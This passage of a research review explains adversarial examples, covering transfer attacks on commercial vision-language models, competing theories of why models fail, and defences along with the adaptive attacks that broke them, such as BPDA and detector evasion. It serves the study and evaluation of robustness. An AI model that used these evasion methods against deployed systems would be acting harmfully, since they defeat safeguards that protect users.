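Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran a larger test with the same budget and 1,000 pairs of photographs per model. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered and target photographs at 0.5 or higher. The average success rate was 86.3% on six open models and 75.0% on six commercial ones. In August 2026 they tested five newer commercial models and found an average of 66.7%, with rates from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2%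 on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The exact success rates are uncertain. Jia and colleagues chose their settings in tests on 100 pairs, where success on the six commercial models averaged 85.5%, ten points higher than on the full set. The main results of Zhao and colleagues also come from 100 pairs. Papers can also disagree about which method works better. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports 26% targeted success for its own method on Claude 3.5, against 7% for the 2025 attack. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, SGHA-Attack succeeded on no more than 3% of photographs, far behind the 2025 attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that attacks in their default form transferred less well to commercial models than to open ones, and recommends using several surrogates and randomly changing the input.

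Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't stop an attacker from making a commercial model describe the wrong subject, but it does make precise control harder. With OpenFlamingo's weights, Schlarmann and Hein could usually force an exact sentence with a budget of 4 brightness levels. The transfer attacks used four times that budget and counted as successful if the description matched the target's general content. When the description had to include every keyword that people had assigned to the target photograph, the CLIP-only version of the improved attack succeeded on 20% of photographs with GPT-6 Astra, 16% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a budget of 4 levels, every transfer attack that Zhao and colleagues tried was weak against the two GPT models.

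Secrecy also makes robustness harder to measure. A tester who used only the older single-encoder attack on these three commercial models would have seen success rates of 3% or less and might have concluded that the models were nearly immune. The improved attack fooled the same models on 60% to 97% of photographs. An attack with the real gradients might do better still, but only the developer or a tester with access to the weights can run one.

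## Why do such different models fail in similar ways?

An adversarial image made for a neural network can also fool a kernel method, an older classifier with a quite different design. Serban and colleagues take this as a sign that different algorithms learn similar decision boundaries, which points to a common cause among image classifiers. Detectors and captioning systems use similar image encoders, so explanations that hold for classifiers should largely hold for them too. It is less clear whether they hold for translation and graph models, because researchers developed most of the explanations below for images.

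### Near-linear behaviour

The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues starts from the fact that an 8-bit image records no difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so changes below that size should not affect a classifier's output. They can still alter the output of a linear classifier if the image has enough pixels, because their tiny effects add up, as they did for the classifier with 1,000 inputs. Deep networks are not linear, but designers keep them close to linear because this makes them easier to train. For example, a common unit called a ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

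The best evidence for the linear account is that the fast gradient sign method works, since it treats the loss as linear and takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that RBF networks, which are strongly nonlinear, were much less vulnerable. They then trained a network on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack. It still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. This fits the linear account, because random changes mostly cancel out and so teach the network little about changes that add up.

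The argument has a gap because it treats the score as fixed while the attack's effect grows with the number of inputs. The score can grow too. With 1,000 inputs, the attack took 1.5 off a score of 1. If a larger image had 10,000 inputs and a score of 10, the attack would take off 15, which is still 1.5 times the score. A large number of inputs therefore makes a linear model fragile only if the score for ordinary images grows more slowly than the attack's effect. The argument also doesn't establish that deep networks have to be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that resists small changes, although ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one.

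Part of this explanation carries over to graphs and text. The changes Nettack computes on a linear model also fool nonlinear GCNs, and flip scores, which assume a constant slope, gave a useful ranking of letter changes in translation. Near-linear behaviour can therefore explain why the gradient helps to find the right word or link. But these attacks make a few large changes instead of thousands of tiny ones, so the adding up of tiny changes can't explain why replacing one word or link is enough.

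### The geometry of many dimensions

Another explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, almost every point is close to an error, even if errors are rare. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If a classifier is wrong wherever the first coordinate exceeds 0.02, it is wrong on about 2.3% of the sphere, but a typical point has to move only about 0.02 to reach an error. That is a short distance, since two random points are typically about 1.41 apart.

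Moving the errors to another region of the same size would not put them farther from most points, because a cap is the shape that keeps the rest of the sphere as far away as possible. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to show that, for a fixed error rate, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. They also trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres of different sizes in 500 dimensions. Some networks made no errors on millions of random test points, but a gradient search still found points that they misclassified.

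Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to images in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), treating each image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Their theorems apply to any classifier but assume that the images of a class are not packed too tightly into a small part of the cube. Real photographs may well be packed this tightly, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and most combinations of pixel values look like static. If the points on the sphere varied in only 25 directions, the standard deviation would be 0.2 instead of 0.01, and a typical point would have to move about 0.4 to reach an error region of similar size. The theorem about error rates also does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

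Experiments also suggest that the number of dimensions isn't decisive. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, changed the CIFAR-10 training images so that they contained mainly the information used by a robust classifier. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was much more robust on the original test images, although the number of pixels was the same. Geometry may limit how robust a classifier can be, but ordinary classifiers seem to be far from that limit.

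The same kind of argument works for discrete inputs, but it is weak for short ones. If an input consists of n fair coin tosses, the number of heads has a standard deviation of √n/2, so an error region that starts two standard deviations above the average is √n changes away from a typical input. That is 100 changes, or 1%, for 10,000 tosses, but between three and four, or about 29%, for 12. Seq2Sick needed an average of 1.8 changes to insert one keyword in sentences of about 12 words. The numbers are not directly comparable because words aren't coin tosses, but high-dimensional geometry gives little reason to expect that so few edits would be enough. The argument has the same difficulty with graph attacks that change two or three links around one node.

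### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues locate the cause in the data. A classifier's training rewards it for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would notice the pattern. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small change to the image can reverse them. In the simplest case there are two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, and a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if

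E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the attacker's worst permitted change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Suppose a faint texture has an average agreement of 0.3 with the label, and the attacker can shift its value by 0.5 on any image. Under attack, the average becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the texture now points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust.

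To test whether ordinary classifiers learn these features, they built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Make a small adversarial change so that the classifier reports the new class.
4. Give the altered image the new label. It still looks like a dog, but its label is "cat".
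5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and their new labels, then test it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the new classes at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that all the dogs might become cats and all the cats might become birds. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images in per cent, for CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet:

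| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would be right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. The fixed rule is the stricter test, because a classifier that learned from the visible objects would label every dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier must have learned mainly from the adversarial changes, and what it learned also worked on real photographs. With random labels, some of the accuracy could come from visible features, because the adversarial changes may slightly strengthen those of the new class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found it accounted for only a small amount of the accuracy.

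This could also explain transfer. If a faint pattern helps to predict the label, different networks will tend to learn it, and a change that reverses the pattern will mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to compute the image changes in the set with fixed-rule labels, then trained five network designs on that set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

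Several groups published comments on these results, and according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical researchers replicated and extended them. But in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other models and from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. These examples come from a quirk of one classifier rather than a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples.

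*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, about the word "useful". It argues that a feature should count as useful only if it helps under several ways of training a model, not just when a classifier learns from labelled images. A pattern that helps with only one kind of training may be a shortcut favoured by that training, in which case the training method would be partly at fault, along with the data.

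The definitions aren't limited to pictures, so a translation model or a graph model could also rely on patterns that predict the right output but are easy to reverse. However, the relabelling experiment seems to have no counterpart for either. The part of the explanation about human perception also fits them less well, because people can read a replaced word but can't see the patterns in an altered photograph.

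### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer with 500 units can represent far more than 500 features if it gives each one a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition. It works because most features are absent from any one input, so the overlaps seldom cause trouble. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the network reads feature j as

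aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

The sum is interference from other features. Suppose 40 features each overlap feature j by 0.1. An ordinary photograph that contains three of them at full strength adds 0.3 to the reading. An attacker who strengthens all 40 by only 0.25 each adds 40 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.0. This is the same amount that feature j would add at full strength, so the rest of the network receives a reading for a feature that the photograph doesn't contain.

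*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported a link between superposition and adversarial examples in very small networks, but left open whether it applied to real ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When each feature is present less often, the network stores more features, and their directions overlap more. They trained 30 such networks with different amounts of overlap and attacked them with input changes 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dropped temporarily when pairs of features took exactly opposite directions.

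Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making a network more robust reduces its superposition. In the toy networks, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, did reduce superposition. For real networks, they compared four copies of ResNet-18, one with ordinary training and three trained against increasingly strong attacks. A real network's features can't be counted directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. In another test, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. An attack that works through many overlapping features should have this effect, though a comparison with random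 noise would show whether other unnatural changes have it too.

The ResNet-18 comparison doesn't show that superposition causes the fragility, because nobody varied superposition in the real networks. A network trained against attacks might store less detail, which would also make what it stores easier to reconstruct. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found something like this in toy networks with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which he treated as non-robust. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting he tried. This result links the superposition account to that of Ilyas and colleagues, but the set-up made it likely. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so with a squared error, failing to reconstruct a weak feature added about 900 times less to the loss.

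The most direct evidence against a simple link comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network effectively stores and tested the prediction that adversarial training always lowers this number. The number fell by up to 60% when networks had to separate ten classes, but as much as doubled when there were only two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Networks with more capacity for their task tended to add features, so a network can store more features and also be more robust. But the estimate depends on the quality of the autoencoders, and a feature count doesn't show whether the features overlap in places where an attacker can exploit them.

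Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied these overlaps directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small linear networks with m hidden units to identify which of k classes had the most evidence in the input. They had a formula for the right answer, so they could check whether an attack had changed that answer. They also used the overlaps between the class directions to derive the most damaging change to the input. The changes that PGD found pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When m equalled k, the classes didn't have to overlap, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

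The same toy networks suggest that attacks transfer between models that arrange their features similarly. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred to other networks. Transfer rose to 98% when the inputs had a strong common pattern of correlations and all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement. Models trained on similar photographs may likewise learn similar overlaps between features.

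Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. For CIFAR-10, they compared the overlaps between classes with each attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer but only 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so interference between the class directions can't fully explain them, although overlaps in earlier layers might contribute. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable but isn't necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, cautions that a formula for an attack doesn't prove that superposition is the source of the weakness.

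Language models are under strong pressure to use superposition. Llama 3 8B, for example, has to score more than 128,000 tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers. Translation models are under the same pressure, but the tests above don't show whether attacks on them exploit the overlap between features. Attacks on graph models don't require superposition. In the toy model that averaged one number per node, a single false link changed the label, although the model had no hidden features.

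### Why graph attacks link unlike nodes

Message passing creates a weakness in graph models. Most of the graphs in these experiments show homophily, meaning linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, so averaging over neighbours removes noise and strengthens the evidence for the right class. But a link to a node of another class adds evidence for the wrong class. Zhan and Pei (2021) note in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* that earlier studies found attackers tend to connect dissimilar nodes.

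Adding false links is often more effective than deleting true ones. Suppose a node and its three neighbours all have a value of +1. Deleting all three links leaves the average at +1, because the node still has its own value. Adding links to five nodes with a value of −1 lowers the average to (4 − 5)/9, or about −0.11, which flips the label. An attacker also has far more missing links than existing ones to choose from.

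The same effect can weaken the class signal across a whole graph. Suppose every node has a value of +1 or −1 according to its class, every node has equally many neighbours, and a share h of them belong to the other class. If the node counts as one of its own neighbours, averaging multiplies its value by

(1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h

When h, the share of a node's neighbors that belong to the other class, is 10%, two rounds of averaging leave 0.8² = 64% of the original signal. If an attacker raises h to 30%, only 0.4² = 16% is left. At 50% the signal disappears, because each node's average weights both classes equally.

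Another way to describe this uses the graph's spectrum, the set of eigenvalues of a matrix built from its links. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a pattern of values over the nodes. The eigenvalue is close to zero if linked nodes have similar values, and larger if their values often differ. One round of averaging multiplies the pattern by 1 − λ, so it keeps smooth patterns and weakens rougher ones. In the example, the class pattern has λ = 2h. Links between unlike nodes raise this from 0.2 to 0.6, so averaging removes most of the pattern the model uses to classify nodes. This account fits an attack on the whole graph better than an attack on one node, which may hardly change the spectrum.

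Much of the harm Metattack did on Cora came from giving the model misleading examples to learn from, not just from averaging each node with more neighbours unlike it. When Metattack changed 20% of Cora's links, it made more changes among the training nodes than there had been links between them. When Zhan and Pei trained a GCN on a different set of labelled nodes from the same poisoned graph, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 80.5%. Their own attack is not allowed to link nodes with very different features, yet they report that it still works.

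Homophily is also a property of the graph, not the model. In a graph where links usually connect different classes, such as buyers with sellers, adding another link between unlike nodes could support the correct prediction. If this explanation is right, the most harmful changes should differ from graph to graph. The explanation has no obvious counterpart for photographs.

### Words that occur together

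For text, one hypothesis is that an attack works by inserting words that often occur with the target word in the training data. This resembles the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If "leash" often appears in English sentences whose German translations contain "Hund" (dog), a translation model may learn to raise the score of "Hund" when the input contains "leash". An attacker could then insert "leash" into a sentence that doesn't mention a dog to make "Hund" appear in the translation.

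Correct translations, such as "dog" and "Hund", also occur together in the training sentence pairs, more reliably than almost any other two words. Many of Seq2Sick's successes came from putting a correct translation of the keyword into the source sentence, which shows that the translator learned the right connection. Only the remaining successes could show that it learned a misleading one, and to establish that, researchers would have to compare the inserted words with equally common ones. A stronger test would be to remove the sentence pairs in which the two words occur together, retrain the translator and see whether the same edit still works.

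Co-occurrence also can't explain every attack on translation. A garbled word such as "Psy6hothearpeiut" is unlikely to appear in the training data, so the translator can't have learned to associate it with "psychopath". It may still respond to pieces of the word, but that is a different kind of error from one caused by co-occurrence.

### Is there a single cause?

In all four tasks, attackers can use the gradient to guide their search for adversarial examples. But having a gradient doesn't make a model fragile. The linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues had simple, exact gradients, yet with enough hidden units they had no adversarial examples. Random typos, chosen without using a gradient, also ruined the output of character-level translators. The success of gradient attacks on all these models is therefore evidence that the same search works on them, not that they share a flaw.

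The explanations for images are also related. In the toy networks, correlations in the data shaped the overlaps between features, those overlaps determined which changes did the most damage, and the network's linear form made those changes easy to compute. Even the relabelling experiment is consistent with both non-robust features and superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that adversarial changes activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a new classifier could learn from them.

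A broader possible explanation is that ordinary training rewards correct outputs on typical inputs and doesn't penalise errors on inputs an attacker might construct. This applies to all four tasks, but it is too general to predict which change will fool a given model. The more specific explanations do predict this, but so far they differ by task: overlapping features for image classifiers, dissimilar neighbours for graphs and associated words for translation.

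The method of Ilyas and colleagues could test beyond images one explanation, that attacks exploit patterns that help models predict. Researchers could alter a few words in each source sentence until a translator inserts a chosen wrong word, leaving out edits that make the word a correct translation. They could then train a new translator on the altered sentences and their wrong translations, and test whether it uses the inserted words correctly when translating ordinary text. If it did, the attack would have exploited such patterns, and if not, the errors would look more like quirks of the first translator.

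## Which defences survive an attacker who knows them?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it, has held up better against informed attackers than most other defences since Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014. Many alternatives only made the gradient hard to use, and attackers soon bypassed them.

### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training replaces each input's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget S:

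min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the untargeted attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For images, one update works like this:

1. Attack each image in a batch using the current weights, usually with PGD.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.
3. Change the weights to reduce that loss.

Each update changes the model, so the attack has to start again for the next batch. With seven PGD steps, an update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

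For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. If the label y is +1 or −1 and no input may change by more than ε, the attacker can reduce the margin y(w·x + b) by up to ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose the product of one input and the label averages only 0.01, and ε is 0.03. A weight of 1 on that input adds 0.01 to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.03. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, although the input would have helped on unaltered images. This is one reason robust models tend to be less accurate, and it matches Ilyas and colleagues' account of useful but non-robust features.

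A deep network has no such exact solution, so the defence depends on how well the attack used in training finds the most harmful changes. If the attack misses them, the model never learns to resist them.

### Defences that only spoil the gradient

Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of their defences relied on denying attackers useful gradients. Its attacks defeated six of these defences completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker set in each paper.

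A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image, so that 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. The rounded value is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero there and PGD has nothing to follow. But the classifier itself is as vulnerable as before, and a change that moves enough pixels past a rounding threshold will still fool it.

An attacker can get around a defence that rounds pixel values by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker applies the rounding when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. The resulting gradient points in a useful direction, but it is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

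Some other defences transform the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one transformation may not work for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many transformations, as the expectation-over-transformation method does for printed objects. Other defences run the image through a long loop of calculations, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

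On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, four of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy when used without adversarial training. Both ImageNet defences fell to 0%. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, was only partly broken and kept 55%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was one of two defences that didn't rely on spoiled gradients. It kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

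The paper also lists warning signs that a test has been misled by a bad gradient:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change.

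An attacker who can change an image without limit could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, so an attack that still fails must be searching badly.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed such tests. They reduced the accuracy of all 13 well below the published figures, and most were no more robust than an undefended model.

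Tramèr and colleagues chose each of the 13 defences to illustrate a different idea, so the sample was not random. But they reported on every defence they had selected, and the developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked. The developers of the other one didn't reply.

The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. One common mistake was using a loss that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose a defence rejects any image with a suspicion score above 3, and the attacker maximises the lead of the wrong class minus the suspicion score. An image with a lead of 10 and a suspicion score of 4 gets 6, but the defence rejects it. Even a perfect search would choose that image over one with a lead of 1 and a suspicion score of 0, which gets only 1 but fools the whole system.

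Against defences that try to detect adversarial examples, attackers often did better by choosing a normal image from another class and altering the input to match its features at an inner layer. The altered image then looks normal to a detector that reads those features. This method resembles the grey-box attack on captioning systems.

Another defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest k values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. An attacker with full access to the model can instead estimate the slope from its outputs at many nearby points, as a black-box attacker would.

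Tramèr and colleagues found that combining another defence with adversarial training often made a model less robust than adversarial training alone, although many papers had claimed that their defence worked best in this combination. If the added defence weakens the attack used in training, the model trains on examples that are too easy.

No single method would have defeated all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This makes it hard to compare large numbers of models, because someone has to study each one.

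### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers still need an automatic test as a starting point, and most use AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size:

- APGD-CE is the self-adjusting version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
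- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss based on ratios of logit differences.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack changes random square areas of the image and uses only the model's outputs.

The ratio loss helps against models with very large logits. In the stop-sign example, the logits were 5, 2 and 1. Multiplying them by 100 doesn't change the label, but the probability of "stop sign" becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The ratio (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 stays the same, so its gradient remains usable. Square Attack needs no gradient, so it helps to expose defences that make gradients unusable.

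AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. If two attacks each break 40% of the images, accuracy is 60% under either one alone but could be as low as 20% under both together. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool.

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* ranks image classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes some kinds of model, such as those with zero gradients, and invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks in case a defence resists only the standard test. A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack may lower it.

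Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers. This table shows the most robust model for each set of images, with accuracy in per cent:

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Under AutoAttack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.00 |

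These are large improvements on the 47% achieved by adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in 2018, and on the undefended CLIP models that fell to 0% on ImageNet. But the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies a quarter of the images when they are altered in ways most people would hardly notice. The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect more recent methods.

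Sources also disagree on which CIFAR-10 model is best. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues first. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each defence. If another attack has fooled MeanSparse on more images than AutoAttack did, the two figures would give different rankings.

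The comparison with the best ordinary models overstates how much robustness reduces accuracy, because those models often have different designs and more training data. Bunzel therefore also matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design. For ImageNet, all 30 robust models had an exact match, and the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. For CIFAR-10, the gap was 7.9 points among the 41 models with an exact match.

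Larger models and more training data have improved robustness, but in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a limit. They fitted formulas to how robustness grows with model size and training data, and these suggested that CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. From a small test, they estimated that people would also get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some of the changes spoil the tiny pictures. Their best model reached about 74%, and they considered it impractical to go far beyond that by scaling alone.

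Robustness also depends on the kind of change used in training. A model trained against ℓ∞ changes has only limited protection against changes measured by another norm. For example, a visible patch pasted on an object falls outside the budget that these benchmarks test.

### Robust image encoders for captioning

A vision-language model is expensive to train, so its developers may not want to repeat the whole process with adversarial images. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues instead retrained only CLIP's image encoder. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, the training problem is

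min over φ of E[ max over δ in S of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ]

This defence is almost the reverse of the grey-box captioning attack, because it keeps the features of an altered photograph close to those of the original. It needs no captions or labels, and the language model needs no retraining because the new encoder still produces features similar to those the model was trained on.

In Malik and colleagues' tests, LLaVA kept almost half of its original caption score under attack when it used a robust encoder, and almost none without one.

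A robust encoder doesn't hide the gradient, so an attacker can adapt to it by running the usual attack through the new encoder and the language model together. An attack computed on the original encoder would be a much weaker test, because it would only measure whether that attack transfers to the new one.

### Translators trained on chosen edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted adversarial training to their character-level translators. They used flip scores to make one edit in every word of each sentence, then trained the model on both the original and the altered sentences. The edits were replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps, in proportions taken from real spelling mistakes. Because they made all the edits at once, the method needed only about three times as much computation as normal training.

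They compared this with training on errors chosen without gradients. The table gives BLEU scores for French–English translation, where "scrambled letters" means that the letters of each word are in random order:

| Training | Original text | Natural errors | Scrambled letters | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 4.75 | 5.36 |
| Random edits of the same four types | 34.48 | 21.59 | 6.82 | 13.60 |
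| Scrambled, keyboard and natural errors | 34.55 | 30.74 | 34.01 | 7.08 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 7.78 | 31.94 |
| Gradient-chosen edits, scrambled letters and natural errors | 37.81 | 30.27 | 34.42 | 30.01 |

Training on edits chosen using gradients protected most of the translation quality and hardly affected the score on original text. Training on a mixture of common errors gave almost no protection against attacker-chosen edits, although that model would have seemed robust to a developer who tested it only on typing errors.

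The figure of 7.08 slightly overstates the model's weakness, because Ebrahimi and colleagues tested models trained on other kinds of noise by adding that noise to the test sentences before making the gradient-chosen edits. But the noise alone can't explain the drop, since this model scored between 30.7 and 34.0 on its own training noise.

A more serious problem with the figure of 31.94 is that the test used the same one-edit-per-word attack as the training, with the same mix of edits. The score therefore shows that the translator learned to resist this attack, not that it would resist a stronger one. A better test would let the attacker make several edits to the same word, recomputing the gradient each time, or try to remove one chosen word from the translation. The protection was narrow, since the translator scored only 7.78 on scrambled letters.

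For word-level translation, Cheng and colleagues trained a transformer on "doubly adversarial" inputs. They used gradients to replace some source words, and altered the earlier target words that the decoder reads so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. The model still had to produce the original translation. On unaltered text, its BLEU score rose by up to 2.8 points for Chinese–English and 1.6 for English–German.

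Adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy in machine translation, whereas it usually lowers it for image classifiers. The altered sentences may have served as extra training data. Cheng and colleagues also reported better results on noisy text, but noise is a weaker test than an attack designed for the finished model. Their method could also introduce errors if a replacement changes the meaning of a sentence. For example, if "he" becomes "she" in the source and the required translation stays the same, the model learns to ignore a word it should translate.

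### Graph models that memorise the answer

Graph defences, like image defences, have often proved weak against attacks designed for them. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested seven popular ones with attacks designed for each. Most were at best slightly more robust than an undefended model, although they had looked much better against attacks that took no account of the defence.

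Adversarial training for graphs had a different fault. In transductive learning, a model trains on the same graph it will label. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a defender could therefore store the original graph and use it whenever an attacker changes a link. The model's answers would stay the same, so it would get a perfect robustness score without having learned anything about attacks.

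In earlier work on graphs, researchers trained an ordinary model, used it to predict labels for the test nodes, and then included those predictions in adversarial training. The final model could memorise which label went with each node's features. On the Cora dataset, Gosch and colleagues found that most of the apparent gain came from these predicted labels, and that adversarial training without them could reduce robustness.

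They therefore kept the test nodes out of the training graph. They also replaced the GCN with GPRGNN, a model that can learn how much to rely on the links. It first computes a vector H of class scores for each node from the node's own features, then combines scores from different distances:

softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂²H + … )

The table of links is scaled as in Nettack's surrogate, and the numbers γ are learned. If γ₀ is large and the others are close to zero, the model relies mainly on a node's own features. If γ₂ is large, it relies more on nodes two links away. A GCN doesn't learn these weights, so training it on attacked graphs can do less to change how false links affect it.

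Gosch and colleagues also limited how many links the attacker could change at each node, usually to half the number it had. Without this limit, an attack on the whole graph can replace nearly all of a node's neighbours, which may change the right answer. The table gives accuracy on Citeseer in per cent, with a total budget of 25% of the links of the nodes under attack. The adversarially trained models learned from attacks with the limit per node:

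| Model | No attack | Attack with limit per node | Attack without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median, an earlier defence | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

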